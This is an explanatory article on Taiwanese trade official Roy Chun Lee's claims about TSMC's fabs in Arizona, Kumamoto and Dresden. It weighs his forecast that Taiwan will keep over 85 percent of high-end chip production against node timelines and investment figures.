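# Roy Chun Lee on TSMC's overseas plants and the fear of hollowing out Taiwan's chip industry

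## Who is Roy Chun Lee, and why do TSMC's plants abroad worry people in Taiwan?

Roy Chun Lee (李淳) is a Taiwanese specialist in trade policy who served as deputy foreign minister in 2023 and then as Taiwan's representative to the European Union and Belgium. He has argued publicly that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, can build plants in the United States, Japan and Germany while Taiwan continues to supply most of the world's high-end chips. Others in Taiwan doubt this and fear that the plants abroad will hollow out the island's chip industry as production, skills or suppliers leave. Some also fear for the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips deters China from attacking.

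### A trade researcher in and out of government

Lee came to the subject of chips through trade negotiation rather than engineering or the chip industry. He spent most of his career at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research (CIER), a think tank in Taipei. He was deputy executive director of its centre for the World Trade Organization (WTO) and regional trade agreements from 2012 to 2023, according to his biography for the 2023 conference of GLOBSEC, a Slovak security forum. During those years he also advised the government on trade negotiations and served as an expert for WTO meetings. His first two degrees are in law, and his doctorate, from the Australian National University, is in public policy.

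Lee became deputy foreign minister in early 2023, one of several academics in the second rank of Premier Chen Chien-jen's cabinet, according to Focus Taiwan's *Full Cabinet lineup settled with appointment of academics, DPP cadres* (2023). The offer visibly surprised him, according to Table.Media's profile *Roy Chun Lee* (2024), in which he spoke of getting the ministry to "think outside the box". He held the job for about a year. President Tsai Ing-wen chose him as envoy to the EU on 29 November 2023, according to Taiwan Today's *President Tsai appoints new envoys to EU, US* (2023). Blanchard (2023), reporting for Reuters, called him "a rising diplomatic star".

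Lee was Taiwan's envoy to the EU and Belgium from January 2024. In July 2025, *Taiwan's top envoy to Germany tapped as next EU representative* (Yang and Teng, 2025) reported that Shieh Jhy-wey would replace him, and a presidential order of 28 August made the change official (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Sweden representative appointed to head German office*, 2025). Shieh still held the post in late October 2026 (Newtalk, *歐盟駐處推漫畫文宣諷中國 一中原則如童話純屬虛構*, 2026).

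Lee went back to CIER. He was an associate research fellow there in March 2026, when he published an article on American tariffs, Lee (2026), in *Implications of the U.S. Tariff Policy on Global Economics and Taiwan's Response*. By August he was senior deputy executive director of its centre for international trade policy, according to a report on a supply chain seminar by 王 (2026), in *張忠謀預言「全球化已死」成真！ 李淳：3年後浮現供應鏈分散效益*. At the seminar Lee argued that investment in spreading out supply chains would start to pay off in about three years, and that spread-out chains would eventually cost less than a return to globalisation. He was speaking of supply chains in general, not TSMC's factories, but his remarks give some idea of his general view.

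Between early 2023 and the summer of 2025, Lee spoke as an official who had to keep to a government line. Published sources sometimes make it unclear which office he held at the time. Taiwan Today's *Taiwan Rep. to the EU gives interview to Dutch's NOS* (2024) uses his later title in its headline, though the Dutch broadcaster recorded him in Taipei in December 2023, when he was still deputy minister.

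Roy Chun Lee has no connection with Chun-Yi Lee, a political scientist who, according to her European Association of Taiwan Studies profile, took her doctorate at Nottingham. He is also a different person from Cabinet spokesperson Michelle Lee and from Taiwan's envoy in Tokyo, who shares the surname.

### Fabs, foundries and nodes

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips designed by other firms. TSMC pioneered the pure foundry business, in which the company sells no chips of its own, and it manufactures chips designed by Apple, Nvidia and Sony. NPR's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan* reports that TSMC has more than 500 customers and, citing "some estimates", that it makes over 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. That figure covers TSMC's fabs everywhere, and it has approximated Taiwan's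 share only because nearly all of them have been in Taiwan.

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Each node is named after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation. The number once matched a real dimension of the transistor, the tiny switch engineers build chips from, but nothing on a 3 nm chip is 3 nm wide. Each new node still packs more transistors into the same area and uses less electricity each time one of them switches.

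AI processors need both of those things. Training or running a large model takes an enormous number of multiplications, most of which a chip can do in parallel, so a chip with more transistors can do more of them at once. Electricity limits how many of these chips a data centre can run. A chip made on an older node does less work for the same power, so the customer has to buy and cool more of them. AI designers don't always use the newest node, but they seldom fall more than a node or so behind. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, used a 4 nm process when TSMC was already selling 3 nm. Few AI designers have an alternative to TSMC, and Morningstar analysts cited by DW (2026) found that nearly all AI companies rely on it.

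A fab abroad that ships its finished wafers back to Taiwan for advanced packaging does only part of the work, whatever its node. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory chips closely in one unit. It matters because a lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, which limits the size of a single chip. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October 2026 call with investors, reports that the company now mass-produces packages five times that area and is developing one fourteen times that area.

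Sources define "advanced" or "high-end" chips differently, which causes confusion. TSMC's accounts include everything at 7 nm and below. By that definition, advanced chips brought in 74 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC (2025): 14 points from 7 nm, 37 from 5 nm and 23 from 3 nm. TSMC has since begun shipping 2 nm chips. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) credits the record quarter to AI demand, and notes that rising 2 nm shipments lowered the profit margin slightly, as new nodes tend to do. A 7 nm chip made in late 2026 therefore still counts as "advanced" in TSMC's accounts, although it is three full generations behind 2 nm.

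### Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden

The three overseas sites differ more than the phrase "TSMC's plants abroad" suggests. As of late 2026 they stand as follows.

| Fab | Owners | Node | Main products | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | TSMC | 4 nm | Processors for AI and phones | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | TSMC | 3 nm | Processors for AI and phones | Third quarter of 2027 (plan) |
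| Kumamoto, first | TSMC, with Sony, Denso and Toyota as minority partners | 28/22 and 16/12 nm | Image sensors, cars, industry | Since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second | As above | 3 nm; originally 7/6 nm | AI and other high-end processors | End of 2027 (original target) |
| Dresden | TSMC 70%; Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each | 28/22 and 16/12 nm | Cars, industry | End of 2027 (target) |

Arizona is by far the largest of the three. NPR lists plans for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, and American pressure and American customers are both driving the expansion. The second fab is ahead of its original schedule. 张 reports that the building is complete and TSMC is installing the machines, and that the company has begun to look at sites outside Arizona, including in Texas.

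Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, told NPR that the company is expanding abroad because of demand, since about 70 percent of its revenue comes from the United States. Lee gives a similar explanation in his March 2026 article, where he puts the share for the United States and Canada together at 75 percent. Huang also said that Taiwan is short of land, water and power, a reason people there hear less often. If that is right, Taiwan could not have accommodated some of the fabs now being built abroad, and it makes little sense to count them as losses.

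TSMC has upgraded its plans for its second fab in Kumamoto. The first fab makes specialty chips on nodes that TSMC introduced at least a decade ago, and it began volume production at the end of 2024 (Futu, 2025). TSMC originally planned to make 7 and 6 nm chips at the second. In December 2025, Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025) reported that the company would use a new Japanese plant for more advanced chips than it had planned. In February 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that the node would be 3 nm. The change means that a plant that would have opened well behind the leading edge will be able to make AI processors.

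That has not happened in Dresden. In TSMC (2023), the company planned to make 40,000 wafers a month there at 28/22 and 16/12 nm, for carmakers and industrial firms. *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab* (TSMC, 2024) gives the same nodes and capacity a year later, along with €5 billion of German state aid towards a total cost of more than €10 billion. These customers have little use for the newest node, because a chip that controls brakes or a factory motor has to be cheap, tolerate heat and stay in supply for many years, and smaller transistors don't help with any of this.

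TSMC's announcements call the Dresden plant "advanced" and "state-of-the-art". That is partly justified for Europe, because Dresden will be the first pure foundry in the EU able to make FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that leak less current than the older flat kind. But TSMC's own accounts class only chips made at 7 nm or below as advanced, and Dresden will make none of those. Its best node is the one that TSMC took to Nanjing, in China, where production began in 2018. Any loss to Taiwan at the leading edge would come from Arizona and, since the change of plan, the second Kumamoto fab, rather than from Dresden or the first Kumamoto fab.

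### What people mean by hollowing out

The worry about TSMC's expansion first became a public dispute over its Nanjing fab. When TSMC announced the fab in 2015, Taiwan already required chipmakers to keep their plants abroad at least one generation behind those at home. TSMC complied but still faced accusations that Taiwan's technology was leaving for China, as TrendForce's *With Deglobalization of Supply Chain Just Starting* (2022) recounts. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, wrote this in December 2022, days after TSMC had moved the first machines into its Arizona fab. By then, the worry had shifted to America and was as much about engineers as machines, with talk of a "mass exodus" of chip professionals.

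Politicians have since taken up this worry. In March 2025, hours after TSMC added US$100 billion to its American plans, Chang Chi-kai, a legislator from the opposition Taiwan People's Party, asked the economy minister, J.W. Kuo, whether the 2 nm and 1.6 nm processes would soon move to America too. Kuo denied it, the Taipei Times reported. The question came up again in January 2026 with the trade deal between Taiwan and the United States, when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America.

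In the debate over TSMC's overseas plants, people use "hollowing out" to mean at least three things. The simplest is falling output, where Taiwan makes fewer chips than it used to. The second is falling share, where Taiwan makes more chips every year but the rest of the world adds capacity faster. The third is losing the leading edge, where the newest node, the research behind it, or the engineers and suppliers who make it work move abroad, regardless of how many wafers Taiwan still produces.

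Hollowing out can be happening by one of these definitions and not by another. TrendForce estimated that in 2022 Taiwan held 93 percent of TSMC's capacity, with about 6 percent in China and 1 percent in the United States. If, as an illustration, capacity in Taiwan then grew by half while capacity abroad grew fivefold, Taiwan's share would drop to about 80 percent. That would be hollowing out if the term means a falling share, but not if it means falling output. Those figures also wouldn't show where TSMC would start making its next node.

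Falling output is the easiest of the three to check, and at present the hardest to believe in. 张 has TSMC planning 13 plants for advanced nodes and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, against five or six abroad. The same plan gives some support to the worry about share, since roughly three in ten of the new plants will stand outside Taiwan, where 7 percent of capacity stood in 2022. (This is only a rough guide, because the plants differ in size and some of them do packaging and make no wafers.)

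The leading edge is harder to judge, partly because it keeps moving. When the second Arizona fab starts making 3 nm chips in 2027, Taiwan will have been making 2 nm chips for well over a year, and TSMC expects volume production of the node after that, A14, in 2028. Taiwan has also tightened its old rule to the "N-2 rule", which requires plants abroad to stay two generations behind those in Taiwan. Such a rule can delay a node's move abroad, but it doesn't limit how many wafers plants there produce or stop engineers from taking jobs in Phoenix.

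Joanne Chiao, the TrendForce analyst, thought in 2022 that Taiwan's workers and suppliers would keep the industry there. Fabs run day and night, and Taiwan has decades of experience staffing them. Suppliers are close by and solve problems together with the foundry. Chiao expected the plants abroad to have very little effect in the short term, but she also expected Taiwan's importance as the world's main chip base to "diminish somewhat over time".

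Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun defended the January 2026 deal by saying that Taiwan was not moving its supply chain to America but building there, which extended its industry without reducing it. DW quotes her using the English words "move" and "build". Her answer reasonably addresses the fear that fabs in Taiwan will close, but it leaves two other concerns. Taiwan's share of the world's chip production could shrink even if no machines leave, and new fabs in Arizona need experienced engineers, who may come from Taiwan.

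## What has Lee said about the overseas plants?

Few comments by Lee on TSMC's overseas plants are known, and most are available only second-hand. While he was in office, the foreign ministry summarised his interviews and speeches in English on its news site, Taiwan Today. The summaries paraphrase his remarks on chips rather than quote them, so they may omit definitions or caveats. His slides from before he took office and an article from after he left are in his own words, but they deal mainly with trade.

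### Supply chains before he took office

Lee studied the movement of factories well before he had to defend it. In *美中貿易戰之趨勢及對臺灣投資與貿易結構之影響* (2021), he and two colleagues at CIER examined how American tariffs on China had diverted trade and led Taiwanese companies to rearrange their supply chains. His slides for a talk on 20 March, *台美經貿合作展望及挑戰* (2022), are on the website of the Formosan Association for Public Affairs, a Taiwanese American lobby group. Supply chains had been built for efficiency, with each step done wherever it cost least. Lee argued in the slides that security and resilience now mattered more, and that production was spreading out again as a result.

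He listed four motives for this. One is autonomy, a country's ability to make critical goods for itself. Another is indispensability, making something other countries can't do without. The others are resilience, the ability to keep supplies coming through a shock such as a pandemic, and diversification, by which Lee meant depending less on Chinese or American supply chains.

The slides then set out what countries do about it. Countries can build capacity at home or bring back production that had moved away (reshoring), move production to a neighbouring country (near-shoring), or move it to one with similar politics (friend-shoring). Making chips in Arizona is reshoring from the American point of view, since the United States once made the most advanced chips itself. An American firm that moves its assembly from China to Mexico is near-shoring, and one that moves it to Japan is friend-shoring.

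The early effect was that Taiwanese companies moved work out of China. According to Lee's slides, they filled about 90 percent of their export orders for information and communications products from China in 2016 and 79 percent in 2020. But the four motives don't all favour Taiwan. An American government that wants autonomy will want fabs in Arizona, while a Taiwanese government that wants to stay indispensable has a reason to keep the newest node at home.

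Lee was optimistic about Taiwan's position and called it the world's most successful supply chain brand among business customers, but he ended with three questions about risk. He asked how Taiwan could reduce the insecurity that others saw in it, and whether there would be an oversupply of chips if every country built its own capacity. He also asked whether Taiwan could lose its place if others jumped ahead in a new technology, such as "third-generation" semiconductors, which use materials like silicon carbide instead of silicon. The last two questions come close to the fear of hollowing out, but they concern foreign competition rather than TSMC's departure. Lee gave no answers in the slides, and the questions don't come up again in the ministry's summaries of what he said in office.

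### The request in Brussels

In March 2023, soon after he became deputy foreign minister, Lee went to the European Parliament to ask for a bilateral investment agreement, a treaty that protects each side's investors. In *EU tells Taiwan to forget about a bilateral investment pact*, Bermingham quotes him as saying the agreement was "top of our agenda" and had been for years. Lee also hinted that a deal could bring more Taiwanese chip investment to Europe.

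EU officials turned him down the same week. They told Bermingham that there was no economic case for a treaty because investors in Taiwan already enjoyed stable conditions, and privately they were reluctant to anger Beijing. The economic reason is plausible, because such treaties matter most where a government might seize a factory or the courts are unreliable, and neither is true of Taiwan or Germany. Few governments recognise Taiwan, so it would have gained more politically from the treaty than its companies would have gained in legal protection. That political gain is also why Beijing would have objected.

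### De Tijd, June 2023: 85 percent and 30 years

Lee made his two boldest claims on 21 June 2023, when he was still deputy foreign minister, in a video interview with Roel Verrycken of the Belgian newspaper De Tijd, which published its article three days later. According to Taiwan Today's *Deputy MOFA Minister Lee gives exclusive interview to De Tijd* (2023), he said that Taiwan would still supply more than 85 percent of the world's high-end chips despite TSMC's expansion abroad, and that China would need at least 30 years to replicate Taiwan's successful model. The ministry paraphrased both claims. Its version of the first doesn't define "high-end" or give a date, and whether the claim holds depends a good deal on both.

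The second claim covers the period to 2053, and whether it is right depends on what he meant by the model. If he meant the ability to make a particular node, 30 years looks far too long. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018. In August 2023, two months after the interview, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry, so China was about five years behind at that node. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights examined a newer Huawei processor and found that SMIC had improved on its 7 nm process but had not matched the 5 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2020.

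Further progress will be harder for SMIC because it can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the light it needed but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. TSMC began using EUV in volume production in 2019, so even the later date would put China about eleven years behind in this technology, well short of thirty.

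Chinese fabs still relied on foreign equipment in late 2026. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would force allied countries to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China. *EU, 美 대중 반도체 장비 수출 통제 'MATCH 법안'에 공동 반발* (이, 2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Congress would have little reason to consider the bill if China could already do without the machines. China's pace depends partly on what Western governments allow, so any fixed number of years is doubtful.

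China can also shorten the wait by acquiring technology from Taiwan, the subject of *Safeguarding the Global Chip Supply* (Simov and Swanström, 2025). Other Taiwanese officials sound less relaxed than Lee did. In June 2026 Chiu Chao-wei, Taiwan's representative in Seoul, called for an alliance with South Korea to block China's advance (Financial News, *Korea and Taiwan should block China’s advance through a technology alliance*, 2026).

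But Lee may have meant a whole foundry business rather than just a node, one with hundreds of foreign customers, suppliers close by and decades of experience in running fabs. His number may come from TSMC, which needed about thirty years from its founding in 1987 to take the lead in manufacturing. This claim is easier to defend but very hard to test, and China could make large numbers of advanced chips for its own companies without ever building such a business.

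### Berlin, November 2023: the case for Dresden

TSMC announced its Dresden plant in August 2023, five months after the EU refused Lee's request. On 13 November, Lee, then deputy foreign minister, argued for the plant in a video speech to the Berlin Taiwan Conference. He said it would greatly improve the security of supply chains and reduce both sides' economic reliance on China, according to a paraphrase in Taiwan Today's *Deputy Foreign Minister Lee delivers speech at German conference* (2023). He also asked Germany to expand its partnership with Taiwan as part of "de-risking", the European policy of cutting risky dependence on China without ending trade.

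His argument is sound for Europe, and the plant's older nodes make it stronger. China is adding capacity in these kinds of chips. In *Semiconductors in EU–Taiwan Relations*, a paper for the French think tank Institut Montaigne based on forty interviews, Duchâtel (2026) warns that this creates a risk of dependence for Europe. A German carmaker that can buy from the Dresden plant has less need to buy from a Chinese fab.

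It is harder to see how the Dresden plant reduces Taiwan's own reliance on China. American demand has changed Taiwan's trade far more than a plant in Germany is likely to. In 2020, Taiwan sent 29.7 percent of its exports to China, 14.2 percent to Hong Kong and only 8.5 percent to the EU, according to Lee's 2022 slides. By 2025 the United States had become its largest market, with 30.9 percent of exports against China's 26 percent, according to Lee's March 2026 article. Exports to the United States grew by 78 percent that year.

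### What Taiwan got in return

Taiwan still has no investment agreement with the EU. The EU listed Taiwan as a possible partner for one in 2015 but had held no talks by the time TSMC chose Dresden, according to SCMP's *Taiwan seeks deeper ties in Europe*. President Lai Ching-te asked for a broader economic partnership agreement in May 2025, according to Taiwan's Presidential Office's *President Lai attends 2025 Europe Day Dinner* (2025). The two sides held their regular trade talks that December, and the European Commission's *EU and Taiwan hold fourth Trade and Investment Dialogue* (2025) covers chips, offshore wind, steel and farm exports but does not mention a treaty. On 1 September 2026, Lai was still saying he hoped European countries would promote agreements on investment and double taxation, according to the Presidential Office's *President Lai attends 2026 EU Investment Forum* (2026).

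TSMC gained more from the plant in Saxony than the Taiwanese government did. Chen and Tsai (2025) note in *Challenges Faced by TSMC and Its Suppliers in Expanding to Europe* that German subsidies, which the European Commission approved in August 2024, will cover about half the cost. Duchâtel finds that Taiwanese suppliers are following TSMC to Saxony and that the plant is helping to link the German industry with the Czech Republic and Poland. This is good business for the suppliers, but people in Taiwan who worry about hollowing out may not welcome it.

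The government's gains are mostly goodwill and access. Wang Mei-hua, then economy minister, told reporters in August 2023 that the investment would "certainly strengthen bilateral relations". Vice President Bi-khim Hsiao spoke inside the European Parliament in November 2025, according to the Taiwanese Presidential Office's *Vice President Hsiao addresses IPAC Annual Summit in Brussels* (2025). A year later the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, met the Commission's industry department in Belgium, according to DIGITIMES's *龔明鑫出訪比利時及波蘭 開啟產業政策對話* (2026). Both visits are hard to credit to the Dresden plant. Hsiao's invitation came from an alliance of legislators critical of China, and Lee had spoken in the Parliament before TSMC announced the plant.

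Part of the trouble was that Taiwan had little leverage. According to SCMP, Taiwanese officials said that Europe should strengthen its ties with Taiwan if it wanted more cooperation on chips, but they also said that TSMC decided for itself where to invest. The government had to approve the Dresden plant, but because the chips were not advanced, nobody expected it to refuse. Europeans had little reason to make diplomatic concessions for a plant that TSMC was already willing to build.

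Taiwanese investment in the EU has also grown without a treaty. By the European Commission's figures, it almost tripled between 2020 and 2024 and stood at €14 billion in June 2025. That counts against Lee's hint in 2023 that an agreement would unlock investment, although Duchâtel considers the total small relative to its potential. He attributes the shortfall to hesitation on both sides. Europeans worry about Beijing's reaction, often more than they need to, and Taiwanese executives see Europe as slow-growing and bureaucratic. He makes nine recommendations in his summary, and an investment agreement is not among them.

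Taiwan got much more from Washington than from Europe. Lee's 2026 article describes a bargain in which Taiwan pledged US$250 billion of investment and received the same tariff rates as Japan, South Korea and the EU, with more than 2,000 products exempt. He calls this "a major achievement". Taiwan was negotiating under the threat of high tariffs, so the comparison makes the American deal look somewhat better than it was. Still, the investment was part of that bargain from the start, whereas TSMC committed to Dresden before Europe had offered Taiwan anything.

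### NOS, December 2023: dispersal and trust

Lee spoke to Sjoerd den Daas of the Dutch broadcaster NOS on 20 December 2023, while still deputy foreign minister, and NOS aired the programme on 2 March 2024. Reuters' *China complains about Dutch news report on Taiwan* independently confirms that the interview took place. It also reports that China's embassy complained about the programme and told NOS not to give a platform to supporters of Taiwanese independence.

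Lee said that Taiwan made over 90 percent of the world's high-end chips, but that Germany, Japan and the United States were competing for TSMC plants, and that this competition would speed up the dispersal of supply chains. Taiwan Today paraphrased him without reporting whether he thought this was good or bad for Taiwan. If he meant the same chips in both interviews, his forecast of more than 85 percent allowed for only a small loss of share.

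He also told NOS that Taiwan's strength lay in its partners' trust as well as its technology, and that China might not win the same trust however much it spent. Trust matters commercially because a chip designer has to give its foundry the complete plans for its product, often years of work, and then depend on it for delivery. A company that fears theft or sanctions will avoid a Chinese foundry even if the price is lower. Taiwan's government has since made trust part of its sales pitch, and at a trade show in September 2026 it presented Taiwan as a democratic and reliable supplier for AI, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026).

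Trust seems to count for less in older chips, since China's expansion in that market threatens to make Europe dependent on Chinese suppliers. Duchâtel suggests that the EU and Taiwan create a "trusted supplier" label and write trustworthiness into procurement rules, which implies that buyers won't pay enough for it on their own.

Lee's argument has a larger gap when it is applied to the overseas plants. Nvidia and Apple trust TSMC, and they can trust it just as well in Arizona. Lee's point about trust explains why customers don't move their orders to China, but not why they would prefer a TSMC fab in Taiwan to one somewhere else.

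### Arizona, after he left office

Lee later used trust as an argument for building abroad. In November 2025, by then a former envoy, he told the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that if people in Taiwan opposed TSMC's American investment and insisted that it stay at home, they would damage its customers' trust. He said the US government might then fully back Intel, the American company that competes with TSMC in making the most advanced chips. "We shouldn't force others to support TSMC's competitor," he said, according to the machine translation in Wccftech's *If TSMC Hadn’t Invested Heavily in Arizona* (2025).

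Washington was already supporting Intel when he said this. It had agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10 percent in the company, five months after TSMC raised its planned investment in the United States to US$165 billion. So the Arizona plants did not keep Washington from backing TSMC's rival. Lee could reply that Washington would have done much more for Intel if TSMC had stayed away. He may be right, since American chip designers would then have had no other source of leading-edge chips at home.

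In his March 2026 article, written after he had returned to CIER as a researcher, Lee stresses demand from TSMC's American customers, who are expanding at home. When he spoke to NOS, he instead described governments competing for plants. Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications for Taiwan, because subsidies can run out while customers who want chips made nearby may keep asking for more.

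In the article, Lee also expects the American deal to cause trouble for Taiwanese farmers, for carmakers and for industries that still face a 15 percent tariff. He does not list the chip industry among those at risk, but he concedes that investment in factories abroad can reduce trade as well as increase it, and that the net effect is uncertain.

The foreign ministry has been firmer than Lee about what must stay in Taiwan. In December 2025 another deputy minister, François Chih-chung Wu, told Agence France-Presse that Taiwan was determined to keep cutting-edge technology at home, according to Taiwan Today's *Deputy FM Wu tells AFP advanced chip production to stay in Taiwan* (2025). This was a statement of policy, whereas Lee's 85 percent was a forecast. Taiwan News quotes Wu's aim of remaining "indispensable", which was one of the motives on Lee's slides in 2022.

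Lee doesn't mention Kumamoto in any of these statements. Japan comes up in the NOS interview as one of the countries competing for TSMC's plants, and in his 2026 article as a competitor whose tariff terms Taiwan wanted to match. He made his forecast to De Tijd two and a half years before TSMC decided to make 3 nm chips in Kumamoto.

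## How much leading-edge production is leaving Taiwan, and does Lee's forecast hold?

In June 2023, Lee forecast that Taiwan would still supply more than 85 percent of the world's high-end chips. TSMC's first Arizona fab had not begun volume production then. It has now been running for two years, and TSMC plans to spend US$265 billion on the site. Whether the forecast holds depends on what the American fabs will make and when, and on which chips count as high-end.

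### From subsidies to tariffs

Washington began by offering the industry US$52 billion through the CHIPS Act of 2022, and by January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded US$30.7 billion to 19 companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). TSMC's award was US$6.6 billion, about a tenth of the US$65 billion it then planned to spend on three Arizona fabs.

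TSMC can also claim a federal tax credit, but its founder, Morris Chang, said the company built in Arizona "at the urging of the U.S. government". Patel, Steven Lee and Koch (2025) quote him in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* and argue that when TSMC says customers drive its overseas plants, it really means governments.

The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs. TSMC raised its commitment to US$165 billion in March 2025, and later that year the US government proposed splitting TSMC's production "50-50" between Taiwan and the United States, Taiwan News reported. The trade deal of January 2026 cut the tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. Taiwan promised US$250 billion of investment in return, and its government would also guarantee up to US$250 billion of credit.

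Commerce Secretary Lutnick added the two sums, called the total a down payment, and said he wanted 40 percent of Taiwan's supply chain in America before Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026). Vice Premier Cheng replied in February that Taiwan could not move 40 percent of its chipmaking abroad.

In July 2026 TSMC pledged another US$100 billion for at least four more plants. Some will make wafers at 2 nm and below, and others will do advanced packaging. The Commerce Department, in an announcement published by NIST (2026), credits the January trade deal, while TSMC credits demand from American customers. In *TSMC Posts Results, Invests $100B More In Arizona*, Lapedus quotes Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, who said TSMC may be responding to new fabs planned by Samsung and by Terafab, a venture with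 Intel as its technology partner. That is close to Lee's argument that staying out of America would help TSMC's competitors.

The dollar figures are a poor guide to what will get built. At a groundbreaking in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, Trump put the total at US$365 billion. TSMC said it was still US$265 billion, but the White House stood by the higher number (Reuters, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). Even the lower number is more than four times TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that the latest US$100 billion had no firm schedule and would depend on the market (transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

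### How far Arizona is behind

The gap between Taiwan and Arizona varies by node.

| Node | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 2022 | Late 2024 | Over two years |
| 3 nm | End of 2022 | Second half of 2027 (target) | Over four and a half years |
| 2 nm | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade (target) | Up to about five years |
| A14 | 2028 (target) | No date | Unknown |

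In late 2025, Lee Yi-yang, Taiwan's envoy in Tokyo, put the gap at about two and a half years. That is roughly right for 4 nm but much too short for 3 nm. The envoy said Arizona could already mass-produce 3 nm chips, but it still can't, although TSMC has brought the start of production forward from 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

The gap between Taiwan and Arizona could narrow at 2 nm. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC planned to start moving equipment into its second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. If the third fab takes about as long as the second to go from moving in equipment to production, it will start making 2 nm chips in the second half of 2028, roughly three years after Taiwan. *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*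 (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that AMD plans to make server processors on the 2 nm line. AMD also plans to use A14 in Arizona, but neither company has given a date.

The N-2 rule, which is supposed to keep overseas plants two generations behind those in Taiwan, appears to be a policy that officials apply when they approve large investments abroad, not a limit set by law. The Statute for Industrial Innovation lets officials refuse an investment that would harm national security, but it doesn't specify a chip generation. If the rule is only a policy, a future government could relax it without going back to the legislature.

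It is also unclear how to count generations. TSMC describes 2 nm as a full step beyond 3 nm and A14 as the next full step. By that count, Arizona will be one generation behind when it starts making 3 nm chips in 2027. It will be two behind only if A16 counts as a separate generation, but TSMC treats A16 as part of the 2 nm family.

### What the forecasts measure

Lien Hsien-ming, president of CIER, the think tank where Lee works, estimated in January 2026 that less than 15 percent of TSMC's high-end processes would be in the United States by the end of Trump's term. He assumed that the third Arizona fab would probably not be in mass production by then. The July pledge barely affects his estimate, because the new plants are unlikely to be running by January 2029. The equipment date for the third fab matters more, because it makes some 2 nm production plausible before then.

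TSMC's own figure is higher but is for a later date. In the *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), held in July, Wei said that around 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nm and newer would be in Arizona once the six fabs then planned were complete. TSMC did not update the figure when it added US$100 billion a year later.

| Figure | Source | Share of what | When |
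|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% in Taiwan | Patel and colleagues | TSMC's total capacity, all nodes | Late 2025 |
| Under 15% in the US | Lien | TSMC's high-end processes | January 2029 |
| About 30% in Arizona | TSMC | TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and newer | On completion of six fabs |
| 40% in the US | Lutnick | Taiwan's supply chain, not defined further | January 2029 |
| 50% in the US | US proposal | TSMC's production | No date |

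Lee's 85 percent forecast is for a share of the world's high-end chips, which none of these figures measures. They have to be combined with TSMC's share of the world market before they can be compared with his forecast.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's high-end chips and no other company makes any in Taiwan. Taiwan's share of world production is then 90 percent multiplied by the fraction of TSMC's high-end output that stays on the island. If 15 percent of TSMC's output moves abroad, Taiwan's share falls to 76.5 percent (0.90 × 0.85), well below Lee's forecast. For Taiwan to stay at 85 percent, no more than about 5.6 percent could move, because 0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 0.944.

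With 15 percent of production abroad, Taiwan would reach the 85 percent Lee forecasts only if TSMC made every high-end chip in the world. But Lien's 15 percent is a maximum. If the actual figure were 5 percent, Taiwan's share would exceed Lee's forecast by half a point.

The answer also depends on how "high-end" is defined. In its accounts, TSMC sets the threshold at 7 nm. Intel, Samsung and SMIC all make chips in that class, so TSMC's share is probably below 90 percent, which leaves even less room for production to move abroad.

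At 3 nm and newer, Lee's forecast looks better for now. These chips brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and TSMC made all of them in Taiwan. TrendForce says Arizona will start making them in 2027 and Kumamoto in 2028. If TSMC eventually makes 30 percent of its 2 nm and newer chips in Arizona, as it has said it will, and holds 90 percent of that market too, Taiwan's share of the world total would fall to 63 percent.

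Lee's forecast is most likely to hold if "high-end" means only the newest node in production. As long as TSMC starts each node in Taiwan, the island will make all of TSMC's newest chips for their first few years, however many fabs open in Arizona. But that claim is much weaker than the one De Tijd's readers probably took from the interview.

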